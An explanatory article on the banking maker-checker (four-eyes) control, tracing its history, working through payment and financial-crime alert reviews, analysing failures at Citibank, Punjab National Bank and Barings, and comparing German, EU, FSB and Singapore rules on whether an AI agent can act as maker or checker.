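# The maker-checker (four-eyes) principle when one of the parties is an AI agent

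## What the maker-checker rule is and how banks came to use it

The maker-checker rule is a control that banks place on payments, loans, changes to customer records and other acts that would be costly to get wrong. One person, the maker, prepares a transaction, file or decision and submits it for approval. A second person, the checker, reviews it and then approves it, returns it or rejects it. It takes effect only after the checker approves it. Bankers also call the rule the four-eyes principle, but "maker-checker" is its usual name in banking software.

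Two older terms overlap with the maker-checker rule. Dual control is any arrangement in which no single person can complete a sensitive act alone. A vault that needs two keys is under dual control, although it involves no maker or checker. Segregation of duties is the division of conflicting tasks among different people, so whoever initiates a payment should not also approve it or reconcile the account afterwards. Usage varies between sources. Open Risk Manual's *Four Eyes Principle* keeps "dual control" for a stricter form in which two people must be present at the same time. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, where national supervisors agree common standards, uses "four-eyes principle" more broadly in its core principles, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), to cover segregation of duties, cross-checking, dual control of assets and double signatures.

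All of these terms originally described work done by people. Banks now have AI systems that prepare compliance work, and some that check it, so it helps to know in some detail what the second person was there to do.

### One payment, from entry to release

Suppose a company asks its bank to send €25,000 to a supplier abroad. A clerk in the payments team, the maker, enters the account to debit, the supplier's name and account number, the amount, the currency and the date. The next steps differ between banks, but the manuals for one widely sold Oracle product give a fair picture. According to *Transaction Authorization*, a bank can require the maker of a cross-border payment, or of any payment above a threshold, to read a preview and tick a box confirming it before the checker sees the payment.

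The payment then joins a list of items with the status "Unauthorized". The checker opens the record and has three choices:

- "Authorize" approves the payment.
- "Reject" stops it, with room for the checker's remarks, and after that the user can no longer modify, delete or copy the entry.
- "Send to Modify" returns it to the maker, again with remarks. The maker can correct it, and it stays unauthorized until a checker approves it.

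None of the three lets the checker correct the payment directly. This is sensible because a checker who changed the amount would become the maker of a new payment that nobody had checked.

The bank can require the checker to retype some fields, typically ones like the amount or the account number. These "re-key" fields appear blank on the approval screen, and the software compares what the checker types with the maker's entry. If the clerk entered €250,000 and the checker, working from the company's instruction, types €25,000, the mismatch reveals the error. Re-keying makes this part of the review an independent check, in which the second reviewer reaches a conclusion without seeing the first reviewer's. Anything the checker only reads on the maker's record gets a primed check, because the maker's answer is already on the screen. The benefit of re-keying is lost if the checker copies the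 figure from somewhere the maker's version is visible.

After approval, software does most of the remaining work. Oracle's *Outbound Transaction Processing* lists some thirty steps for an outgoing payment. The system validates the account number's format, looks for a duplicate, compares the amount with authorization limits to route the payment to the matching approval queue, and screens the parties against sanctions lists. Then it posts the debits and credits and sends the payment message to the network. The checker is not involved again unless a limit or an exception sends the payment back to a person. Once the message has been sent, recovering the money can depend on the recipient's cooperation or on a court, as Citibank found in 2020 after three people had approved a mistaken payment.

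The checker here mostly compares the instruction with the record to see that they agree. A forged instruction defeats this check, since maker and checker will both type the forger's account number and the fields will match. Banks therefore add controls to verify that the instruction is genuine. *Wire Transfer Internal Controls*, a guide from the NCUA, the federal regulator of US credit unions, includes calling the customer back and setting clear requirements for identifying whoever ordered the transfer. Material from the FDIC, the US deposit insurer, likewise pairs callbacks with separating the staff who originate, receive, test and approve transfers.

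For ordinary payments, the comparison is the main part of the checker's job, but some items in an approval queue require judgment. Another Oracle manual, for lending software, describes a checker who considers whether a transaction would raise a customer's credit limit to an acceptable level, and no instruction defines what is acceptable.

### From two keys to an approval queue

Banks had two-person locks long before they had approval queues. *The Glory Of American Locks*, in Invention & Technology, describes Linus Yale Jr.'s Double Dial lock of 1863, which had two dials of a hundred numbers each. Its owner could set it to open on either combination or only on both. The surviving explanations suggest that distrust of cashiers was at most part of the reason banks wanted the second combination. In the late 1860s robbers kidnapped a series of bank managers, and bankers who had been reluctant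 to buy time locks, which nobody can open before a set hour, changed their minds.

Franklin McDuffee of Rochester, New Hampshire, combined the two ideas in his *Improvement in combined time and combination locks* (1876). The cashier could open the safe alone during business hours, once the clockwork had released the bolt. At any other time the lock also needed the president's combination, and neither officer knew the other's. McDuffee argued that if no one officer could open the safe, robbers who meant to force the staff to open it would have to "assemble too many persons for safety". He also cited the risk that a stopped clock would lock the officers out. The same mechanism would obviously stop a cashier from emptying the safe at night, but McDuffee did not base his case on that.

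Banks still use this kind of joint custody. When a bank takes in valuables for safekeeping, for instance, good practice is for two employees to list the items together and then hold them in the vault under dual control. The president who dials a combination at midnight may ask why the cashier wants the safe open, but the lock requires only a second person's presence and consent.

Countersigning a document demands more of the second person than opening a lock does, at least in principle, because the signer can read the amount and the payee. It is harder to date when banks first required countersigning than when they adopted the locks, and they used both for a long time. By about 2000, countersigning was routine enough for supervisors to use it as a standard example. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks in the United States. Its handbook for examiners,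 *Internal Control* (2001), proposes that management at an appropriate level approve every transaction above a set limit, with two signatures on the approval. It also calls for staff in sensitive positions to be away for two consecutive weeks each year. The usual reasoning is that many frauds need daily attention, and a substitute may notice what the absent colleague was hiding.

International standards also moved toward requiring such controls. The Basel Committee published a framework for internal control in 1998, and its current core principles expect laws, regulations or supervisors to require banks to have controls of this kind. Supervisors could then check for a practice that had previously been a bank's own policy.

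Software then changed how the checker worked. The two people no longer had to share a room or work on the same day, and the system could block an approval from the maker's own login, which paper could not do. But a clerk who countersigned a paper order often had the customer's letter pinned to it. A checker working through a queue sees the record that the maker typed and may have to go and find the letter, which there is less reason to do when the record is convenient to use.

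### What the second person is for

Three purposes run together in this history, and it helps to pull them apart, because they ask for different things from the checker.

One purpose of the rule is to catch honest errors. The OCC lists distraction, carelessness, fatigue, errors in judgement and unclear instructions among the causes of mistakes that a control system may detect, and adds that the people running the controls are subject to the same weaknesses. For this purpose, the checker's rank and loyalty matter far less than whether the checker and maker get the same items wrong. If a second clerk misreads a smudged figure the same way the first did, the check misses that error, however diligent the second clerk is.

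The maker-checker rule works differently against fraud by a single insider. The maker knows exactly what is wrong with the payment and hopes it will go through. Because the maker does not control the checker, the maker has to recruit or deceive a second person. The checker's skill is useful but secondary. NCUA allows a credit union with few staff to have a member of its board or supervisory committee approve wire transfers. Such a person may well be worse than a payments clerk at spotting a wrong digit, but the arrangement is still a good obstacle to a dishonest clerk. It fails if the two collude, or if the clerk knows the approver's password.

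The rule also makes named people responsible for each transaction. NCUA expects a credit union to give specific employees the authority to request or approve wires, and the Basel principles call for clear delegation of authority, such as loan approval limits. When a payment is wrong, the bank can find out who prepared it, who approved it and whether each had the authority to do so. This only works if the people named can explain their decisions and bear the consequences.

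An arrangement can serve one of these purposes and fail another. A clerk who re-enters their own payments a day later will catch some typing errors but not their own fraud. A manager who signs everything unread leaves a clear record of who was responsible, but a dishonest maker will soon learn that the signature is no obstacle. Asking whether a checker "satisfies" the four-eyes principle can leave unclear which purpose is meant.

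### One alert, from first review to report

Compliance departments apply the same rule to alerts, which are warnings that a transaction or customer may be linked to financial crime. Suppose a café's account normally receives about £15,000 a month, nearly all of it from card payments. In one week someone deposits £40,000 in cash at four branches, and the owner sends most of it to a trading company in a country where the café has no known business. The bank's monitoring system raises an alert.

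A first-level analyst reviews the transactions, what the bank knows about the customer and earlier alerts on the account, then either closes the alert with a written reason or escalates it. Most alerts have innocent explanations, and this one may too. Perhaps the owner sold a van and some kitchen equipment, and the trading company supplies coffee. Escalating an innocent case is a false alarm, and closing a truly suspicious one is a miss.

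If the analyst escalates, a second-level reviewer, usually more experienced and with more time per case, opens a fuller investigation. The reviewer may trace who owns the trading company, ask the branch what the depositor said, and look for other customers who pay the same recipient. The reviewer then recommends closing the case or reporting it. Under the Basel principles, a bank must have a dedicated officer to whom staff report suspicious transactions, and in many banks this officer or a delegate makes the final decision. Reports go to the financial intelligence unit, the national agency that collects them.

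Banks add two further reviews to this path, and their names are easy to confuse. In quality control, a colleague reads the draft report, or the reasons for closing the alert, before the compliance decision takes effect. In quality assurance, a reviewer checks completed work, usually a sample, to measure how often analysts err and to correct the causes. If the café's alert was wrongly closed in March and falls into a sample in June, the bank can reopen the case, but the money left in March. If the alert is never sampled, quality assurance won't catch the error.

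Internal audit is further removed from the work than quality control, whose reviewers are part of the operation. The Basel Committee's *Internal audit and control frameworks* (2026) requires auditors to be independent of the activities they audit and keeps them out of designing or operating particular controls. The committee also warns that continuous routine work can weaken an auditor's critical judgement, and recommends rotating staff. The same risk probably applies to a reviewer who reads fifty alert closures a day.

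In maker-checker terms, the first-level analyst is the maker, and the second-level or quality-control reviewer is the checker. An escalated alert is meant to get a second reader, but a closed alert may get one only if the bank applies quality control to closures, and departments differ in how many closures they cover. Misses therefore tend to be among the alerts that get less review. A bank worried mainly about misses would review closures more than escalations.

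Staff sometimes close alerts improperly. In its *Guidance on combating high-end money laundering* (December 2025), the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), the city's banking supervisor, reported on a review of how banks there deal with sophisticated money laundering. All the banks reviewed had monitoring systems that could identify unusual transactions and generate alerts, but staff closed certain alerts without sufficient justification or analysis. Some of these alerts concerned large deposits from opaque sources such as cash. Others concerned significant dealings with third parties whose connection to the customer the bank did not always understand, or transfers involving places with no apparent link to the customer. HKMA gave no count and found the banks' controls adequate in general, so the review shows that the problem exists but not how common it is. HKMA also did not report whether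 a second reviewer had looked at any of these closures.

A second review is harder for an alert like the café's than for a payment. The checker has no instruction to compare the analyst's decision with, and the decision can be wrong even when all the facts are correct. Two competent reviewers can read the same file and disagree about whether the story of the van is plausible, and their disagreement does not reveal which of them is mistaken. Mistakes are also less likely to come to light. A supplier who has not received €25,000 will call, but the bank often never learns whether a customer it cleared was laundering money.

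The second reviewer of an alert also usually starts from the first analyst's written reasons. Well-written reasons for closing a case are persuasive whether or not the analyst looked at the right things. Compliance work has no exact counterpart to the blank re-key field. A bank could have the second reviewer decide before reading the first decision, but that means doing much of the work twice.

### Where an AI agent comes in

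An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools and data, with limited human direction. The monitoring rule that flagged the café's cash deposits is not an agent because it only applies a fixed test. Given the alert, an agent could retrieve a year of transactions, look up the trading company in a corporate register, search for earlier alerts, decide to query another database based on the results, and write a recommendation with reasons. Its output would look very much like a first-level analyst's file.

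Since either party to a review can be a person or an agent, four pairings are possible.

| Pairing | What it could look like for one alert |
| --- | --- |
| Person checks person | An analyst closes the alert and a senior colleague reads the reasons before the closure takes effect |
| Person checks agent | An agent gathers the evidence and drafts the decision; an analyst approves, returns or rejects it |
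| Agent checks person | An analyst writes the closure, and an agent compares it with the file and flags gaps |
| Agent checks agent | One agent drafts the decision and another reviews it, with people seeing samples or disputed cases |

The older texts didn't need to cover whether the agent in the last three rows counts as one of the two reviewers. In 2001 the OCC listed "computer-programmed controls", along with management review, as a way to check that recorded amounts are accurate, but it assigned approval of large transactions to management. An agent that weighs evidence and recommends closing a case falls somewhere between a programmed control and a manager.

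The answer may also depend on the purpose. If the purpose is to catch errors, it matters which cases the agent gets wrong and whether the person paired with it gets the same ones wrong. If it is to prevent fraud, it matters who can change the agent's instructions or the data it reads, since a maker who can do either has in effect chosen the checker. If it is to assign responsibility, a person has to answer for the decision, because the bank can log every step the agent took but cannot discipline it. That person may have read very little of the file.

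Even the first row of the table is less safe than it looks. Suppose the analyst and the senior colleague both work from a case summary that an agent wrote, and the summary leaves out one of the four branches where the cash came in. Two people will be on record as having reviewed the alert, but neither will find the missing deposit unless one of them goes back to the account itself.

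## Case reports of errors and frauds that passed two or more people

Reviewers who don't rely on the same summary can still make the same mistake if they share a wrong belief about their software. This happened at Citibank on 11 August 2020, when three people approved a payment more than a hundred times larger than the one they meant to send.

### Citibank's payment to Revlon's lenders

Most of the public detail comes from the lawsuit over who could keep the money. Judge Jesse Furman of the federal district court in New York set out the facts in a February 2021 opinion, *In re Citibank August 11, 2020 Wire Transfers*. Citibank was the administrative agent for a $1.8 billion loan to the cosmetics company Revlon, so it collected Revlon's payments and passed them on to the lenders. On August 11, 2020, it meant to pass on about $7.8 million in interest.

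Some of Revlon's lenders were exchanging their share of the loan for a different loan. Citibank's software, an Oracle product called Flexcube, had no simple way to settle with those lenders and leave the others in place. The easiest method was to enter the transaction as if Revlon were paying everyone off, which it was not. Flexcube would then send each lender the interest owed, and staff would divert the principal, the sum originally lent, to a "wash account", an internal account that keeps the money inside the bank.

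To divert the principal to the wash account, the maker had to enter that account in the "PRINCIPAL", "FRONT" and "FUND" fields. Citibank's written instructions listed all three, but the maker set only "PRINCIPAL". As a result, Flexcube was set to wire the principal to the lenders.

Citibank used what it called a six-eye procedure for such payments. The maker and the checker both worked for Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company, and a senior manager at Citibank in Delaware gave the final approval. All three believed that setting "PRINCIPAL" was enough. The manager had considered where the principal would go but reached the wrong answer, noting in the approval that it was going to the wash account.

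Flexcube then displayed a warning that funds would leave the bank, without giving an amount, and asked whether to continue. The three expected $7.8 million in interest to leave the bank, so the warning seemed normal and they went ahead. Citibank discovered the next day that it had mistakenly sent the lenders more than $900 million of its own money. The district court let some of them keep about $500 million, but an appeals court vacated that ruling in September 2022 (Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor, 2022).

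All three people shared a misunderstanding. They could be called careless, since the instructions were available and evidently none of them followed them, but each reviewer did check the setting they thought mattered and found it as they expected. Checking that setting more carefully would have led to the same approval. It is clearer from the opinion that they shared this belief than how they came to hold it. The field's name probably contributed, because "PRINCIPAL" sounds like the field that controls the principal. The maker and checker also worked for the same contractor, where a habit can spread easily.

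The three people together were therefore almost as likely to miss the error as any one of them alone. Re-keying would not have helped either, because a checker who set up the payment again from scratch would have filled in the same single field. An approval screen that showed the total about to leave the bank probably would have helped, because all three knew it should be about $7.8 million.

### The $81 trillion credit

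In April 2024 Citigroup, Citibank's parent company, credited a customer's account with $81 trillion instead of $280. The Financial Times reported the error in February 2025, and the other press accounts are based on its report. According to Fortune (2025), a payments employee missed the error, as did a second official assigned to check the transaction before it went through at the start of the next business day. A third employee noticed a problem with the bank's account balances and caught the payment 90 minutes after it was posted. Citigroup reversed it several hours later. No funds left the bank, according to Reuters' *Citigroup mistakenly credits customer account with $81 trillion* (2025).

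The $81 trillion was more than thirty times Citigroup's total assets. Nobody with any knowledge of banking could think it correct, so the checker probably approved it through inattention rather than a shared misunderstanding like the one in the Revlon case. The Financial Times reported that staff were using a backup screen whose amount field came pre-filled with zeros, which they had to delete. That explains the maker's error and perhaps part of the checker's, since a long row of digits on a rarely used screen is harder to read than "$81 trillion" in a headline. Neither employee has given a public account, so inattention is an inference from the size of the amount.

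A simple limit on the amount would have stopped this payment without a second person. It would not reliably have stopped the Revlon payment, because an agent bank sometimes has to pass on $900 million.

### Punjab National Bank

Errors like these happen among people who all want the payment to be right. In 2018, however, Punjab National Bank (PNB), a large state-controlled Indian bank, disclosed a fraud in which, prosecutors say, its own staff defeated the control on payment messages.

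The fraud used letters of undertaking, in which an Indian bank guarantees a foreign bank's loan to an Indian importer. Under PNB's procedure, the importer applied with documents about the goods, and the branch head approved the guarantee if the importer had a sufficient credit limit or put up cash. Officials in the foreign exchange department then sent the guarantee over SWIFT, the interbank messaging network, and entered it in PNB's core system, where the rest of the bank could see the liability.

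SWIFT messages at the Mumbai branch also needed a sender and a reviewer. But Gokulnath Shetty, a deputy manager there, had passwords that let him act as both, according to court documents and bank executives cited in Reuters' *PNB fraud* (2018). In at least some instances, a more junior official could do the same. One senior PNB executive told Reuters that sharing passwords was not best practice but happened in busy branches, where staff did each other's work.

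Prosecutors say Shetty then left the guarantees out of the core system. PNB had not linked that system to SWIFT, so a guarantee appeared on the bank's books only if someone typed it in. The foreign bank had a valid message from PNB that Shetty's superiors had no record of.

Reports give different sums for the fraud because they count different transactions. Gujarathi (2025), in *Order Below Exhibit No. 517*, a ruling by a special judge in Mumbai, puts the prosecution's total at 1,214 guarantees worth about $3.73 billion, issued between 2011 and 2017 for companies of the jeweller Nirav Modi. PNB did not lose all of that, since the companies used new guarantees to repay earlier loans. Its loss came from the last 150, issued in early 2017, and was about 65 billion rupees (roughly $1 billion), according to the bank officials whose evidence Goozée (2022), in *The Government of India v Nirav Deepak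 Modi*, reviewed for an English extradition court. Prosecutors put a separate set of transactions, for companies run by Modi's uncle, at about 71 billion rupees, according to a court order on Indian Kanoon (2022), a database of Indian judgments. Press totals of about $2 billion include both the loss on the 150 guarantees and the transactions for the uncle's companies.

Many other people at PNB could have noticed. The bank's own investigators blamed failings by 54 officials, according to Onmanorama's *Lapses at many levels of bank led to huge PNB fraud* (2018), which carries a Reuters account of their 162-page report. Among their findings:

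- Internal rules required the branch to compare its SWIFT log with the core system every day. The investigators thought that this one step would have exposed the fraud at the start.
- The regional office received two of twelve monthly reconciliation reports from the branch in the last year and still certified that the branch complied with the rules.
- Senior inspectors visited the branch ten times between 2010 and 2017 and reported nothing adverse.
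- Shetty's approval limit should have been 2.5 million rupees, but he had unlimited powers. The investigators did not explain how he came to have them.

The central bank had also warned PNB. It says it confidentially warned banks about misuse of SWIFT at least three times from August 2016 on (Reserve Bank of India, 2018). According to Gujarathi, one of these warnings followed a similar fraud at another state bank and advised banks to consider linking SWIFT to their core systems and to define which large transactions needed a third level of authorization. In October 2016 the central bank sent PNB an urgent questionnaire, and PNB falsely replied that it sent SWIFT messages only after an entry in the core system.

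The fraud ended when someone else took over Shetty's work. PNB's policy was to move officers after three years, but Shetty stayed at the branch for seven, despite three transfer orders. He retired in May 2017. When Modi's companies asked for new guarantees the following January, a manager who had not dealt with the earlier ones told a colleague to insist on full cash cover. The companies answered that they had used the facility for years without it. Staff then searched the core system for the earlier guarantees and did not find them. The two-week absences in the OCC's handbook are meant to expose frauds like this, and one might have done so six years earlier.

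No trial has yet settled the facts needed to classify the case. Goozée found enough evidence for a court to convict Modi of conspiring with bank officials, which is a lower standard than finding him guilty. Modi's lawyers argued that PNB had openly given the companies an ordinary credit facility, but Goozée thought that hard to reconcile with guarantees missing from the bank's own books. Modi and Shetty deny wrongdoing. Karnik (2024), in *Gokulnath Raghu Shetty vs Central Bureau Of Investigation And Anr*, granted Shetty bail at the Bombay High Court. Shetty had by then spent almost six years in custody, and the trial court had not yet framed charges. In March 2026 an English court refused Modi's application to reopen the extradition appeal, according to 3 Raymond Buildings (2026), the chambers of India's barristers.

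According to the prosecution, a customer colluded with bank staff, and the scheme got as far as it did because the bank did not separate duties. Whenever Shetty used both logins, the system recorded two approvals, although one person had given both. It is less clear whether the junior official was a willing partner. A relative told Reuters that the official had only followed orders and did not know what he was doing. The result for the bank was much the same either way. Above the branch level, the failure was mostly inattention, although somebody also gave the central bank a false answer.

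Two people had previously been enough to send a SWIFT message at PNB, The Quint reported. The bank responded by setting up a unit in Mumbai to reauthorize most of the branches' messages. The unit's position outside the branches is probably the important change, because Shetty might also have ended up with a third login at his own branch.

Having many reviewers made it harder to hold anyone responsible, because each could blame another. Gujarathi dropped the case against a former executive director, reasoning that it was the job of branch officers and auditors to catch the fraud. A partner at one of PNB's external audit firms had told Reuters that auditors could not detect transactions that were off the books. In a similar but smaller case before the Patna High Court (2026), a rural bank clerk accused over payments made on forged certificates argued that he was merely the "Maker" and that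 senior officials had to verify and approve every transaction. This was his defence, not a finding.

### Barings

Barings, a London merchant bank, collapsed in February 1995. Nick Leeson traded futures for its Singapore subsidiary and also ran the office that settled and recorded those trades, so there was almost no second person checking them. In its July 1995 inquiry report, the Bank of England's Board of Banking Supervision described how Leeson put losing trades in an account numbered 88888 and kept that account out of most of the reports sent to London. The losses exceeded £800 million, more than the bank's capital.

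Leeson handled settlement as well as trading, so he received the exchange's statements himself. A separate person in charge of settlement would have received them and asked whose account 88888 was. Barings knew the roles were not separated, because its internal auditors visited Singapore in 1994 and warned that Leeson could both start a transaction and see that the office recorded it as he wished. They recommended splitting the roles, but management had not done so effectively by the time the bank failed.

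Other people did review parts of Leeson's work. Managers in London approved large transfers to Singapore to cover the deposits the exchange demanded, without matching them to trades they knew about. Early in 1995 outside auditors rightly questioned a gap of about £50 million in the accounts, but they accepted forged letters that came through Leeson, the person they were checking. Even a competent and honest reviewer is in a weak position when they depend on the maker for evidence.

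### What kind of failure each was

| Case | Main failure | How it came to light |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Citibank and Revlon, 2020 | Shared misunderstanding of three software fields | Citibank staff found it the next day |
| Citigroup credit, 2024 | Inattention, as far as the public facts go | A third employee saw a problem in account balances after 90 minutes |
| Punjab National Bank, 2011–2017 | Alleged collusion, helped by a missing separation and by inattention higher up | Other staff handled a new request after the deputy manager retired |
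| Barings, 1992–1995 | Missing separation | A settlements clerk sent from London could not reconcile the accounts |

These failures call for different remedies. A more alert checker would have stopped the $81 trillion credit but not the Revlon payment. To stop that payment, the bank needed someone who understood the software differently or looked at different information. To prevent collusion, it matters more that the maker cannot choose or pressure the checker. Barings lacked a checker, so it first needed to have one.

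An AI agent in the checker's place would very probably have flagged the $81 trillion error. It might have caught the Revlon error if it compared the entry with the written instructions, but if it had learned the task from past entries, it could have picked up the team's habit. An agent with access only to PNB's core system would have found nothing, because the guarantees were not recorded there.

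These guesses about old cases can't be tested on new ones, because no public report from 2025 or 2026 appears to document a financial firm's AI output that passed human approval and then proved wrong. The lack of reports is weak evidence that this has not happened. The $81 trillion credit became public ten months later, through a newspaper with access to an internal account of it. If an analyst approved an agent's faulty draft, the bank's records might show only the analyst's mistake. What banks do publish often leaves out the approval step. For example, in 2026 the Indian bank IDFC First received a forensic review by the accounting firm KPMG of a fraud of about 6.5 billion rupees at one branch. Outlook Business reported that the review found collusion between bank employees, government officials and outsiders, but the published summary does not explain how the payments passed approval.

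A more basic limit is that case reports do not count the errors that checkers caught. Suppose makers at one bank enter 1,000 wrong payments in a year and checkers return 990 of them. At another bank of the same size, makers enter 20 wrong payments and checkers return 10. Ten errors get through at each bank, so the case reports would look alike, although the first bank's checkers catch 99% of errors and the second bank's catch half. *Bank error in your favor* (Lang, 2025) reports that Citigroup had ten near misses of at least $1 billion in 2024. Without the number of large errors that Citigroup's checkers sent back, we cannot work out how good those checkers were.

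The cases that become public are also unusual. When a dispute over $500 million goes to court, the court publishes what each approver believed. There is no public record of a €900 duplicate payment that the supplier returns, or of a fraud in which the maker and checker are still cooperating. The four cases therefore show that each kind of failure occurs, but not how often. To measure how often, a bank would need to count what its checkers returned and later compare a sample of what they approved with the original instructions.

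## What rules and banking software require of the two parties

Prosecutors say one deputy manager at Punjab National Bank used two logins, and the messaging system recorded a sender and a reviewer. This satisfied the software's requirement for two different users, but the bank presumably also wanted the reviewer to be a second human being, preferably one who did not take orders from the first. A rule can impose any of these requirements without the others, and the difference matters when one of the parties may be an AI agent. An agent can easily be a different user but not a human being, and it is hard to say what it would mean for an agent to belong to a different department.

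### Two votes on a German loan

Germany has an unusually detailed rule for the second party in lending. It appears in *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (MaRisk, 2026), a circular from the financial supervisor, BaFin, on how banks must organise their risk management. The version of 30 June 2026 applies to banks that the European Central Bank does not supervise directly, so it covers most German banks but not the largest.

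MaRisk divides lending between two areas of the bank. *Markt* (the sales side) initiates the loan and casts one vote, and *Marktfolge* (roughly, the credit back office) casts the other. A loan that carries significant risk needs both votes in favour. If the votes differ, the bank must refuse the loan or pass the decision to a higher level. If a committee decides, the bank must set the majorities so that the other members cannot outvote Marktfolge.

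Suppose a bakery chain wants to borrow €2 million for a new production hall. A relationship manager in Markt collects the accounts, writes up the case and votes yes. An analyst in Marktfolge then reviews the file. The analyst does not have to repeat the work, but BaFin asks for at least a check that the case is plausible in substance. The analyst considers how much weight Markt's vote deserves, whether the reasoning is coherent, and whether the amount and form of the loan are defensible. The analyst must have access to all the important documents. BaFin accepts this as sufficient, although the check is primed because the analyst can read Markt's conclusion first.

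BaFin is much stricter about the analyst's place in the organization. The two areas must be separate all the way up to the management board, in both professional and disciplinary matters, even when someone is standing in for an absent colleague. BaFin allows a unit that is independent of Markt but reports to the same board member to handle some other tasks, such as reviewing legal risks, but not to cast the second vote. The relationship manager's superiors therefore have no authority over the analyst until the two reporting lines meet at the board.

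The exceptions are revealing about what BaFin thinks the second vote is for:

- A bank may decide that loans without significant risk need only one vote. BaFin expects standardised mass lending to fall into this group as a rule.
- One internal vote can also be enough when an outside party initiates the loan. Development loans often reach a bank through the borrower's own bank, for example. If the loan carries significant risk, the remaining vote must come from people independent of sales.
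- A very small bank, with average total assets of up to €1 billion, can do without the two votes if the managing directors themselves process and decide the risky loans.
- For a loan to one of the bank's own employees there is usually no sales side. Another office that is not processing the loan should take part, and BaFin suggests the personnel department.

Personnel staff probably know little about credit. BaFin seems to value their independence from the people processing the loan more than their ability to find mistakes, which makes sense if the main worry is favouritism.

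BaFin's rules on voting neither allow nor forbid a machine casting one of the votes, but the wording favors a human voter. The explanatory notes give the second vote to a responsible employee ("Mitarbeiter"). Under the same rules, a managing director's personal power to approve loans does not pass automatically to a deputy below board level, so it matters to BaFin who makes the decision.

BaFin does expect some automation, however. A bank must describe each decision-maker's powers and limits, as well as any use of automated models. It must also specify the products, customer segments and limits for which it allows automated decisions. These provisions fit together most naturally if automation is mainly for loans that need only one vote. A bank could, for example, let a scoring model decide consumer loans of up to €10,000 and still require two people to decide the bakery's loan. A bank that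 wanted to count a model as Marktfolge's vote would have to argue that "Mitarbeiter" describes only the usual case. That argument seems weak, although the text does not rule it out.

BaFin's treatment of property valuation suggests how it might view an agent that drafts a vote and leaves the decision to a person. Banks may use advanced statistical models to value collateral if they know the method, input data and assumptions, but the human expert remains responsible for the valuation. An analyst in Marktfolge who signs a vote that an agent drafted would be in a similar position.

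This arrangement can satisfy every requirement even if the file is read only once. If an agent assembles the bakery's accounts for both areas and overlooks a €400,000 tax debt, the relationship manager and the analyst will both start from figures that are too good. They report to different board members, and the analyst has access to the tax papers. But the rules allow the analyst to check that the case is plausible without redoing the figures, and with the debt missing, it is plausible. Organisational separation does not protect against a shared-input error like this.

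One BaFin provision could help by analogy. It requires a bank to judge the borrower's default risk itself, using its own information, and not to rely solely on outside credit assessments. BaFin wrote the provision with ratings in mind, and its reasoning applies fairly well to a vendor's agent, but a supervisor would have to extend the provision to cover such agents.

The voting rules cover credit decisions, not alerts about financial crime. For those alerts, BaFin only reminds banks that the money-laundering rules always apply.

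### Rules that name human beings

EU law has for decades required at least two people to effectively direct a bank's business, and Article 13 of the Capital Requirements Directive of 2013 makes this a condition for licensing the bank. Lawyers often call this the four-eyes principle too, but it concerns who runs the bank and does not require two people to approve any particular payment or alert.

The two directors have to be human, so an agent cannot be one of them. Under the directive, members of a bank's management body are expected to have a good reputation, suitable experience and enough time for the job, and the German Banking Act defines a bank's managers as natural persons. The two do not have to be organisationally separate, since they sit on the same board. Under MaRisk, every managing director is responsible for the bank's proper organisation, however the board has divided its duties,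 and can meet that responsibility only if able to judge the risks. These rules do not prevent both directors from relying on the same agent's briefing.

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act comes closer to a maker-checker rule for AI output, but it covers only remote biometric identification. People sometimes cite it as if it were a general rule. Remote biometric identification systems identify people, typically at a distance and without their active involvement, by comparing a face or another bodily feature with a database. An organisation using such a system may not act on a match unless at least two natural persons with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

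The Act's two-person requirement does not cover systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, so a bank's usual check of a new customer's selfie against a passport photo is exempt. The requirement also does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for this class of system. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to 2 December 2027 at the latest, so the date in the 2024 text may no longer apply.

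Article 14(5) does not govern compliance alerts. An alert about cash deposits at four branches, or about a customer's name that resembles one on a sanctions list, involves no biometric match. The Act classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect financial fraud. The high-risk credit systems need human oversight under the rest of Article 14, but the oversight does not have to involve two people.

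The word "separately" suggests an independent check, but the Act does not define it. According to the recitals, which explain the law but are not binding, the two people can come from the same organisation, and one can be the person operating the system. It may be enough that the system automatically logs their separate verifications. The EU thus requires two people but may accept two log entries as proof that there were two, and Punjab National Bank also had two log entries.

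| Rule | Must the second party be human? | Must it be organisationally separate? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MaRisk, two votes on a risky loan | The wording assumes an employee, without expressly excluding a machine | Yes, up to the management board |
| EU banking law, two directors | Yes | No |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Yes, and so must the first | No |
| Usual ban on self-approval in software | No | No, a different user is enough |

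### What the newer guidance on AI adds

These rules either predate AI agents or deal with something else. Supervisors have begun to publish guidance on AI in finance, but so far it mostly leaves the bank to decide whether an agent can be a checker.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates the work of national financial authorities, published *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* on 10 June 2026 for consultation until 22 July. The paper offers twelve practices as options rather than as an international standard. The tenth is appropriate and effective human oversight, which should fit the materiality, risk, autonomy, complexity and explainability of each use of AI.

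BaFin's MaRisk requires two votes on a risky loan, whoever prepared the file, whereas under the FSB's practice a bank starts from the AI system and works out how much human attention it needs. An agent that summarises old alerts for training purposes might need very little. An agent that closes live alerts would need much more, and the bank would have to justify the amount. The practice is voluntary, so it does not require two people to approve anything. The FSB also reminds institutions that they must still meet local legal requirements, so a German bank could not use the practice to drop the second vote.

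Singapore has gone further towards formal expectations. On 7 October 2026 the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), its central bank and financial supervisor, issued guidelines on managing AI risk. They apply to all financial institutions and all forms of AI, including agents, according to Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation. Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026) reports that MAS expects institutions to oversee AI risks with clear accountability, manage them throughout a system's life and manage the risks of third-party AI, all in proportion to the risk.

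Banks have until 7 October 2027 to comply with the parts of the MAS guidelines on oversight and risk management systems, and until 7 October 2028 to comply with those on life cycle controls. Simmons & Simmons' *MAS Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management* (2026) outlines the November 2025 draft, which put human oversight among the life cycle controls. If the final version keeps it there, the part most relevant to a checker will apply last. *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* (Tan, 2026) reports that MAS also intends to consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance would be useful for agents.

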